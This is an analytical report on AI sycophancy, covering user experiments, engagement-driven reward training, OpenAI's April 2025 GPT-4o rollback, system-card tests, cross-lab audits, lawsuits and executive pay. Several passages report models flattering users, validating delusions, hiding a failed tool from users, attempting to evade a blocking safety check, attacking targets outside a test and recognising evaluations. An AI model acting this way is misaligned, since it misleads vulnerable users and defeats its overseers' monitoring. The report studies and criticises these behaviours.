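Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with one of the versions. By the end, those with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). About 16% of the people assigned an AI did not complete all 12 sessions, and this rate did not differ significantly between versions. This is weak evidence about retention, because the researchers paid people to take part and added a $10 bonus for finishing.

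Companies can observe whether users actually return, and Meta has published some results. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active on days 8 to 14. Users whose share of heart-emoji "Love" reactions was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If 30% of users normally stayed, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 31.6%. These results are only correlations, since people who like the product may both send hearts and come back, whatever the model's manner.

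Han and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict Love reactions and tested the result on Meta AI's users. They compared three versions, which all had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety but had weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on Love. The 0.1 and 0.3 versions received 9.7% and 28% more Love reactions than the version with no weight on Love. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and with too much optimisation the model began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to get more Love reactions.

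This shows that a company can train a model to win affection and get it from real users. But a bubbly tone isn't the same as unwarranted agreement, and Han and colleagues' live result measures reactions rather than retention. They suggest using the reward model as a launch gate, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, so that no release would lower the Love rate. This would protect the model's appeal to users regardless of what produces it.

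*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an older experiment that did measure retention. Researchers on the Chai chatbot platform compared the same bot with and without a reward model that picked the most engaging of several replies, and reported the relative increase in retention. However, the reward model was based on data such as how many messages a user went on to send and whether they asked for a different reply. An engaging reply need not be agreeable, so the test doesn't isolate sycophancy either.

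*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations ran more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Messages in which the chatbot ascribed grand significance also predicted longer conversations. But the participants had been through delusional spirals, and someone in a spiral might both invite such messages and keep chatting.

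*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a thumbs-up more often than conversations in general. When the distortion had actually happened, ratings fell well below average if it had affected users' value judgements or actions, but stayed above average if it had affected their beliefs about reality. One plausible reason is that people who have acted on bad advice can see the consequences, while people who still hold a false belief see no reason to complain.

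### The April 2025 update

The nearest thing to a field test of sycophancy and retention took place at OpenAI. In GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

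Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 20%, the overall gap is:

0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.06

Training then discourages flattery. If the weight is 40%, the gap becomes:

0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.08

Training now encourages flattery, although the primary reward signal still discourages it. Training can amplify a small reward gap into a large change in behaviour, so the gap's change from negative to positive matters more than these figures suggest. OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights of the reward signals.

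Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that engineers built many candidate versions of the update, narrowed them to the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

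This reflects how users actually behaved, so it is better evidence on retention than any of the surveys. It is still weak evidence about sycophancy, because HH included several other changes and neither OpenAI nor the reporters said how large the increase was.

OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs on fixed sets of prompts before users see a model, also generally looked good. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, partly because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. The team found it too prone to prolonging conversations and to validating users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack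 channel to discuss the sycophancy. If these employees are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the problem before the launch, and the company's own account understates the warning.

OpenAI launched anyway because the users who had tried the model liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and when one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

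In the rollback, OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lacked later gains in maths, science and coding.

### What OpenAI was measuring

OpenAI had many measures in April 2025. The table combines OpenAI's description of the launch process with reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

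| Measure | Status in April 2025 | Part in the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | In use | Generally looked good |
| Thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences | In use | Favoured the update |
| Daily return to ChatGPT | In use | Favoured the update |
| Safety tests | In use, and could block a launch | Aimed mostly at harm by malicious users |
| Expert "vibe checks" | In use | Raised doubts, which OpenAI overruled |
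| Tests for mirroring and emotional reliance | Research only | None |
| Sycophancy test for deployment | Did not exist | None |
| Search of conversations for signs of distress | Did not exist | None |

The measures that favoured the launch tracked approval and use. The only check that detected the sycophancy relied on judgement and produced no score, although people already knew how to test for it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI's own Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour.

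A better A/B test might still have missed the problem. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people at ChatGPT's size, but only about 70 in a test group of 100,000. Even if all 70 had a terrible experience, the average rating would barely change.

A company also can't treat return visits or heavier use as proof that its users are better off. When researchers from OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people through a month of daily use, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study can't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

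OpenAI's two posts made a series of promises. It would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process
- treat problems of personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations
- change how it used feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction"
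- let users choose between several default personalities.

The promise to block launches is the strongest, because it allows a qualitative objection to stop a launch even when the metrics are good. The promise about long-term satisfaction is weaker than it sounds, because a user who enjoys being flattered for six months is also satisfied in the long term. The measure would catch flattery only if people tired of it or came to regret the advice. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

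### Growth targets and a colder ChatGPT

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI's hiring of an audience measurement company in early 2023 was controversial, because staff had previously judged their work by how impressive the research was. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. An OpenAI spokesperson defended it on the grounds that people come back to a product that is useful. That is partly reasonable, but the measure does not distinguish between people who return for help and those who return for praise.

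GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and challenged delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now accommodate those users. OpenAI gave customers a choice of personalities, including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

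The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* links the episode to the growth OpenAI needed to support a valuation of about $500 billion. It paraphrases Turley as saying that GPT-5 wasn't connecting "emotionally enough". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report only that he said the new version wasn't connecting with users, and adding "emotionally" changes the meaning. Staff could meet a target of 5% more daily users without making the model more agreeable, for example with faster answers or a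 better search tool. But when managers set that target while complaining that a less validating model had failed to connect, a warmer tone is an obvious thing to try.

Ibrahim and colleagues' results also suggest that letting users choose a model's personality may not reduce sycophancy. When people could choose freely among three styles, most picked the sycophantic one.

### Why flattery might cost a company money

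Cheng and colleagues argue that developers lack incentives to curb sycophancy because it encourages adoption and engagement. This overstates the case, since OpenAI released an update that had won its A/B test and pulled it within days. Agreeable models also have drawbacks, which differ by customer.

A business that pays for an assistant usually wants work it can rely on. A company that uses one to review contracts loses money when the model approves a bad clause because the employee who drafted it thinks it is good. The company can also compare the model's answers with those of its own lawyers before signing up. Somebody asking whether they treated their sister fairly has no such check. Competition for business customers should therefore discourage agreement with errors much more than competition for people seeking personal advice does.

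The argument is sensible, but direct evidence for it is hard to find. The experiments by Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues used online participants with personal problems, and Meta's data came from a consumer chatbot. OpenAI's decision to keep GG may also complicate the argument, because the company valued the gains in maths, science and coding enough to accept a model that its chief executive considered too flattering. Customers who pay for accuracy in those subjects may get flattery with it, and will object only if it damages their work.

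Sycophancy could also damage a company's reputation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions of ChatGPT, describes a user who had been convinced that a project would succeed and later felt foolish for trusting the flattery. A model that accepts every correction also loses its value as an analyst for people who want accuracy. Only about 1.3% of the discussions reported a loss of trust, and about 10% were positive about sycophancy or related behaviour. People who post about a chatbot aren't a representative sample of paying customers, so these figures can't show how many customers a company would gain or lose.

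Legal costs could be larger. By late November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for weeks before he killed himself. These cases involve much more than agreement, but they attach a financial cost to harms that ratings and return visits don't measure.

Sycophancy harms a company in these ways only if somebody notices it. Users mocked the April update because its praise was ridiculous, and OpenAI reversed it within days. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat study, a subtler model politely told participants that their behaviour had been reasonable. They called it objective about as often as other participants called the critical model objective, and they rated its quality higher. A bad reputation can stop a company from selling crude flattery, but it protects customers much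 less from agreement that they mistake for good judgement.

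## What the leading developers publish about sycophancy

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results from its own sycophancy test. According to secondary accounts, GPT-4o scored 14.5% and two GPT-5 models scored 5.2% and 4%, reductions of 64% and 72%. Sycophancy in live use reportedly fell by similar amounts, 69% and 75%.

A percentage fall doesn't measure how often users encountered sycophancy. If 10% of GPT-4o's live replies were sycophantic, a 69% fall would leave 31,000 sycophantic replies in every million. If only 1% were, it would leave 3,100. A single score can also miss a weakness, such as GPT-5's on the ELEPHANT benchmark.

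### OpenAI's 2026 system cards

OpenAI's recent system cards don't show whether the improvement lasted. The text of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives no sycophancy score. Neither do the safety and alignment sections of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, or its appendices on two smaller models and a line of always-on agents. OpenAI may still run the test without publishing the results. The GPT-5.6 card mentions "Model Spec evals", which could well cover sycophancy, since the Model Spec discourages it. But the only result the card's text gives from those evals is how often the model reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored.

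The Astra card's alignment section is mostly about agents that break rules or mislead users about their work. Some of this behaviour comes close to sycophancy. In one test, OpenAI gave models a task that needed a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to mention the problem. A model that hides the failure gives the user the answer they hoped for. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, hid the failure ten times as often as Astra. But a model could be honest about a failed tool and still give in to a user who insists on a false claim.

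### Deployment simulation

OpenAI has a method that could supply the missing rate for live use. In deployment simulation, a new model answers real conversations that people have already had with an older one. To forecast how Sol would behave in ChatGPT, OpenAI took these steps:

1. It drew a random sample of past conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out conversations that involved more than text.
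2. It removed the last reply from each conversation and had Sol write a new one.
3. An automated grader labelled the new replies for unwanted behaviour.
4. It repeated the process with GPT-5.5 writing the new replies, and compared the two sets of labels.

The results estimate how often behaviours would occur in ordinary use, which most tests can't do. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break its harassment policy. It also forecast that the share of replies breaking its mental health rules would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, while the share breaking its sexual content rules would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. Using a separate set of labels for misaligned behaviour, the simulation predicted 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task. Sycophancy is not among the behaviours OpenAI names in the text.

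OpenAI checks the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and comparing the result with what GPT-5.5 really did. It expresses the gap as a multiplicative error:

error = the larger of (simulated rate / real rate) and (real rate / simulated rate)

The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. With an error of 1.5, a simulated rate of 3% could mean a real rate of 2% or 4.5%. A predicted change of 10% is much smaller than these errors, so OpenAI compares one simulation with another, hoping that both contain the same errors.

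The comparison has its own weaknesses. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it didn't adjust for testing many behaviours at once. If it tested 20 behaviours and none had changed, it could expect up to two false alarms. OpenAI also hasn't been able to check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 fairly, because it has since changed the simulation.

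Still, this would be a good way to measure opening sycophancy and how often models give in to pushback, because the users are real, and so are the frequency and quality of their arguments. Labelling would be the hard part, because a grader can recognise harassment from the reply alone but needs a standard for what a well-judged answer would have been to recognise unwarranted agreement.

For agreement drift, replacing only the last reply creates a further problem, because the older model wrote all the earlier ones. Suppose the old model is the invented one from earlier, whose agreement levelled off at about 67% in long conversations. A new model agrees again 80% of the time after agreeing, and 10% of the time after not agreeing. If it writes only the last reply in the old model's conversations, its rate of agreement will be:

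0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.57

If the new model writes every reply itself, its rate will settle where a = 0.8a + 0.1(1 − a), which gives a = 0.33. The simulation would show a fall from 67% to 57%, but users would eventually see a fall to 33%. For the same reason, a new model that drifted more than the old one would look better than it was. To fix this, OpenAI would have to simulate the user as well, and would lose some of the realism that makes the method attractive.

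For Astra, OpenAI describes deployment simulation only on its own employees' work in Codex, its coding agent. On 54,218 matched tasks, the grader flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. OpenAI had raised the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11. The text names some of them, including deception, reward hacking and credential searching, but not sycophancy. Even if sycophancy were among the unnamed categories, engineers fixing software would be a poor sample for studying it, since they can check answers by running the code and presumably seldom ask for personal advice.

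### When a patient suggests the diagnosis

Two other OpenAI tests do put a user's opinion in the prompt. In one, a patient asks a health question and proposes a diagnosis, and in the other, a user suggests the answer to a moral question. Comparing answers with and without the suggestion shows whether it had any effect. A second model, the monitor, then reads the first model's reasoning trace and judges whether the suggestion influenced the answer.

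OpenAI reports the monitor's performance as g-mean², the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. It would score the same whether the suggestion had swayed 15% of answers or 60%, so readers can't calculate the rate of sycophancy from the score.

The Astra card allows a rough lower bound on how often the patient's opinion had an effect. OpenAI treats a result as unreliable, and doesn't report it, if the suggestion had a detectable effect in fewer than 10% of instances. It reports the patient test for both Sol and Astra, so the patient's opinion must have affected at least 10% of instances in most of the reasoning settings it tried. Some of that influence may have been legitimate, since a patient can be right and the clinical evidence may support them.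 The true rate of sycophancy could therefore be well below 10% or well above it.

When the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers in these tests, its reasoning trace often gave a rationale that looked independent of the patient, so a grader who read only the reasoning would miss many cases of influence. Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did.

OpenAI also runs long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which an adversarial user adapts to the model's replies. Astra did better than Sol in all three areas. The score is the share of the assistant's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, so it doesn't show when in a conversation the failures happen. In conversations with ten replies, a model that always failed only on the last reply would score 90%, the same as one that always failed only on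 the first, even though only the former gets worse under pressure. If OpenAI scored each turn separately and added questions on which the user is wrong, it would have most of what a drift test needs.

### Anthropic's behavioural audits

Anthropic looks for sycophancy with an automated behavioural audit, in which one model, the auditor, tests another. The auditor plays the user in a conversation of many turns and invents the rest of the setting, including the system prompt and the results of any software tools. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as sycophancy. Petri, a tool that Anthropic has released for other researchers, works the same way.

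In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic audited OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The auditor was a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and the judge was Claude Opus 4. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns (16 from each side) and another 250 conversations of 80 turns.

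They concluded that every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree. Most of this was excessive agreement and praise. More seriously, models sometimes endorsed the decisions of simulated users who appeared to be delusional, often with signs of psychosis or mania. This was especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. One simulated user had stopped taking an antipsychotic drug and believed that people like them could put out streetlights by walking under them. GPT-4.1 praised the user's courage and told them they were part of something bigger than a personal story.

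The exception for o3 is only partial, because the extreme form of sycophancy appeared in all six models. In one conversation with o3, the auditor played a cancer patient who suspected their oncologist of poisoning them, and the story grew to include several murders and organised crime. The model, whose system prompt encouraged it to emphasise empathy, kept validating the patient's fears, gave detailed advice on collecting evidence, and never suggested that the patient might need a mental health assessment.

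Bowman and colleagues also found that the extreme form generally emerged gradually. A model would begin by questioning the delusion and suggesting that the user seek help, then start encouraging the delusion after the user had ignored this for a few turns. This is agreement drift as defined earlier, since the user had offered no new evidence. It is also the clearest account of drift in the work covered here that the two companies have published about their own models. However, the account is a description of transcripts, and the judge's scores are averages over many conversations, so they don't show at which turn each model began encouraging the delusion or how many conversations followed this pattern.

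Bowman and colleagues write that the absolute scores aren't meaningful, because they depend heavily on what the auditor chose to explore from a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 starting prompts. They believe that clear differences between models generally reflect differences in behaviour. That is reasonable for large gaps, but small ones could depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose one model flatters users in 40% of conversations about delusions and 10% of those about business plans, and another does so in 20% and 25%. If 80% of the prompts are about delusions and the rest are about business plans, the first model scores 34% and the second 21%. If those proportions are reversed, the first scores 16% and the second 24%.

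A later audit by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, shows how sensitive such rates are to wording. The institute used a version of Petri to put Astra in simulated security tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and looked for attacks on targets outside the test. According to the Astra card, Astra made such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Sycophancy is a very different subject, but audits for it also depend on how the system prompt is written, as the instruction to o3 about empathy suggests.

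Anthropic also used its own model to judge its own models. The judge didn't know which model it was scoring, except in rare cases where a model identified itself, and Bowman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 was among the worst for the extreme form of sycophancy. Both facts count against crude favouritism. A shared blind spot is harder to rule out. If Claude Opus 4 tends to mistake warm validation for good support, it may both flatter users and fail to mark other models down for doing the same. The researchers' own review of transcripts helps, but they considered the automated scores most consistently reasonable for dangerous misuse and made no such claim for sycophancy.

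The conversations ran through each developer's API, with some external safety filters relaxed, and the auditor wrote its own system prompts. The results therefore don't describe ChatGPT or the Claude app. They cover models from mid-2025, before GPT-5's release.

### Following a score from one release to the next

Developers have good reasons to change their tests, since old ones become too easy and researchers find mistakes in them, but each change interrupts the record of scores over time. In both 2026 cards, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards generally aren't comparable with new ones. To allow comparison, it reruns older models on the tests it reports and prints their scores next to the new model's.

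On 22 September, OpenAI added results from "slightly updated" versions of several alignment tests to the Astra card. One test counts how often a model tries to get round a safety check that has just blocked it. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 5% in the original card and 7.3% on the updated test. On the test with the broken search tool, Sol's failure rate was originally ten times Astra's. An appendix from the following week gives 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of nearly 50. Anyone who compared an old figure for one model with a new figure for the other could report an improvement or decline that came mostly from the change in the test.

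GPT-5's sycophancy score of 5.2% is a poor baseline for any later model that OpenAI tests differently. Anthropic's behavioural audits also need a fresh comparison each time, because Anthropic replaces the models that serve as auditor and judge.

Outside testers could provide more continuity and would remove the conflict of interest in a company grading itself. OpenAI already gives several of them early access, but in the 2026 cards their published work on behaviour covers sabotage, deception, cheating and whether a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. The 2025 exchange with Anthropic is unusual because a competitor with no reason to be lenient tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy and published the results.

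All of these results are harder to interpret because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In the simulated Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% for the models in the original conversations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such awareness in 41.1% of its samples from Astra at a high reasoning setting. Because of this and its limited testing time, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. A model might likewise be more candid with a simulated user who is obviously seeking praise than with a real one. Conversations taken from ordinary ChatGPT use should give fewer clues that the model is being tested, and OpenAI found that Sol almost never reasoned about grading or monitoring when responding in them.

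### Targets and launch gates

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Blocking a launch on those grounds requires a test, a pass mark and a rule for what happens if a model fails. OpenAI published a test score for GPT-5, but in the text of the two 2026 cards it does not state a maximum rate of sycophancy or describe a release that depended on one.

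After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, OpenAI began requiring new models of Astra's class to go through "blocking alignment evaluations" before wider use inside the company. It doesn't name sycophancy among these evaluations or state their pass marks.

OpenAI does publish numerical thresholds for dangerous knowledge. On a test of problem-solving in virology, the threshold is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. Astra scored 55.8%. A model that crosses enough of these thresholds can still launch, but OpenAI treats it as more dangerous and adds safeguards. Researchers could base a similar threshold for sycophancy on how often doctors, lawyers or counsellors give way without good reason when asked the same questions under the same pressure.

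Even when OpenAI measures a behaviour, it doesn't always publish the standard it applies. It forecast a 40% rise in rule-breaking sexual content from GPT-5.6 Sol and judged that the model still met its "safety bar" because the rate remained low, but it didn't say what rate would have failed. State attorneys general have asked AI companies to publish their sycophancy results, but without a pass mark, readers still couldn't tell what score would have failed.

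The kind of pass mark also matters. OpenAI could easily adopt a rule that a new model must not be significantly worse than the last. It often describes small declines on its other safety tests as not statistically significant, which is fair for a single comparison, but over several releases such a rule could let the failure rate climb. If a test has 1,000 prompts and the old model fails 5.2% of them, a new model could fail 6.2% and the difference would be well within chance. Five such increases in a row would raise the rate to 10.2%, even though every model had passed. A fixed limit would prevent this, provided that OpenAI kept the test the same or reran the older models whenever the test changed.

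## Whether pay or performance reviews depend on it

A launch limit applies to a model, but the people who train and release it have incentives set by performance reviews, bonuses and the value of their shares. In their letter of 9 December 2025, US Attorneys General asked 13 AI companies to change those incentives too. In item 7 of their 16 demands, they asked companies to name executives responsible for sycophantic and delusional outputs, and to include safety outcomes in employees' and leaders' performance metrics, alongside growth and revenue. In item 6, they asked companies to keep revenue optimisation separate from decisions about model safety.

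### The demand and where it came from

Several of the attorneys general's items repeat, almost word for word, proposals that Georgetown Law (2025) had published five weeks earlier. Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, wrote those proposals, including one about executive pay that the attorneys general left out.

| Subject | Georgetown Law, 3 November | Attorneys General, 9 December |
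|---|---|---|
| Named executives | Responsible for sycophancy | Responsible for sycophantic and delusional outputs, and for releases |
| Performance metrics | Include safety outcomes | Include safety outcomes |
| Revenue | Separate from safety decisions | Separate from safety decisions |
| Executive pay | Must not reward sycophantic design that raises retention at the expense of safety | No demand |
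| Deadline for commitments | None | 16 January 2026 |

A performance metric can affect pay through a bonus, a promotion or the next grant of shares, but it doesn't have to. A company could therefore satisfy item 7 by adding a line to its review forms, even if that line never affects anyone's pay.

Item 7 also leaves "safety outcomes" undefined. The attorneys general define sycophancy broadly enough to include fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and their definition of "delusional output" covers anything false or likely to mislead. If a company links pay to safety in general, very little of that pay may depend on sycophancy. Suppose 20% of a manager's bonus depends on a safety score that averages five measures, one of which is sycophancy. Sycophancy then determines 4% of the bonus, or $4,000 out of a possible $100,000. The manager could also offset a worse sycophancy score with a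 better one on cybersecurity.

The proposal on executive pay works differently, because it would take a reward away instead of adding one. It would also be difficult to apply. OpenAI's A/B test of HH, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, couldn't isolate the effect of flattery on daily use. To do that, OpenAI would have had to test a second version that was less agreeable but otherwise the same. If HH had raised daily returns by 2 points and the second version by 1.5, a bonus plan that followed the proposal would credit executives with 1.5. (These numbers are invented.)

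Items 6 and 7 are in some tension. Item 6 would keep revenue out of safety decisions, but item 7 lets a company keep judging the same leader on revenue as long as it also judges them on safety. That leader still has to weigh revenue against safety whenever a flattering model sells well.

Georgetown Law also lists questions that would show whether the link is purely nominal. What percentage of executive or employee performance metrics explicitly include safety or sycophancy goals? How does the company quantify progress? How often in the past year did a safety review override a plan to make money? Nguyen, Meyer and Levine doubted that companies would adopt their proposals voluntarily, because the proposals might conflict with how companies make money.

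### After the deadline

None of the 13 companies appears to have published a reply. Digital Policy Alert's *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies*, an entry in a policy tracker, records the letter but no later step. The attorneys general asked for answers by email, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General said the coalition also wanted meetings with his office and New Jersey's, so companies may well have made commitments in private.

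At least one recipient, xAI, met some of the states' lawyers that winter, but the discussion was about non-consensual intimate images made with Grok, according to Mondaq's *35 State AGs Don't Grok XAI, Issue Letter Of Concern*. In January, the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Demands More Action from xAI* announced a further letter on that subject. The announcement mentioned the December letter but not any replies to it.

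The states then turned to investigations and lawsuits, mainly against OpenAI. Florida sued the company in June 2026. The same month, Ghaffary and Larson (2026) reported in *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of US state attorneys general* that a group of states had requested information from OpenAI on a wide range of topics. OpenAI said it was cooperating but wouldn't say which states were involved or what they had asked for, so it is unclear whether the states asked about performance metrics.

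On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. At least four of them (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia) had signed the December letter. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Faces Fresh Legal Challenge As Eight US States Sue Over ChatGPT* reports that the states allege OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Arizona's attorney general described "a trained tendency toward agreement" that overwhelms the product's safeguards.

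Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that Arizona also argues OpenAI let commercial priorities overshadow essential safety measures. This allegation is close to the concern behind item 6, but no court has ruled on it. Evidence about how OpenAI sets goals and rewards its staff would bear directly on the allegation, so the lawsuits could eventually make internal documents public.

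When eight states sued OpenAI, its public response covered its product and policy but not its incentives. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports that the company pointed to its protections for children and said it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". California followed with its own suit in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

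### Executive pay at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's pay became partly visible on 26 October 2026, when the company filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* gives the 2025 figures for its three top executives:

| Pay in 2025 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Daniela Amodei, president | Krishna Rao, finance chief |
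|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $0.65m | $0.65m | $0.71m |
| Stock awards | $9.26m | $9.26m | None |
| Options | $4.03m | $4.03m | None |
| Other | $4.01m | $2.46m | $0.01m |
| Total | $17.96m | $16.41m | $0.72m |

Equity therefore made up 74% of Dario Amodei's pay and 81% of Daniela Amodei's. Rao received no new equity that year, but he already held most of a 2024 grant of 14 million options. Anthropic says it pays executives mainly in equity to keep them and to align their incentives with long-term shareholder value.

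The performance condition on the stock awards is the registration of the share sale, which is unrelated to how Claude behaves. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the units the Amodeis received in June 2025 vest in instalments, provided that they remain employed and the registration statement takes effect. It describes the same two conditions for the 1.86 million units that Rao received in February 2026.

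Once those conditions are met, the value of an award depends on the share price. Each of the Amodeis received 1,717,000 units, which Anthropic valued at $9.26 million when it granted them. By the end of the year, at $17.66 a share, each award was worth $30.3 million. An executive paid this way gains from anything that makes the company more valuable, which might be a better coding model, a reputation for safety or, if customers pay for one, a more flattering assistant.

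Anthropic's unusual governance gives some people more independence from the share price. Delaware law requires the company, as a public benefit corporation, to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, and Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives a fixed annual fee. Directors who aren't employees will get $100,000 a year in cash, but also $325,000 in stock.

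Anthropic's board could easily tie executive pay to safety. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the committee that oversees the company's executive pay. He is also one of two members of its safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so he could take a sycophancy score from that committee and turn it into a bonus target in the other.

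OpenAI's executive pay is less visible. The company submitted its own S-1 confidentially in June 2026, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). In September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because its work on AI safety had to progress further first. Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects the company to be ready to go public in 2027. A public filing with details of executive pay may therefore be some time away.

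Brockman also said that OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from corporate customers. Those customers are the most likely to penalise a model for agreeing with errors, so equity in OpenAI may give staff a reason to make its models accurate at work but little reason to make them less flattering in personal conversations.

### What ordinary staff are rewarded for

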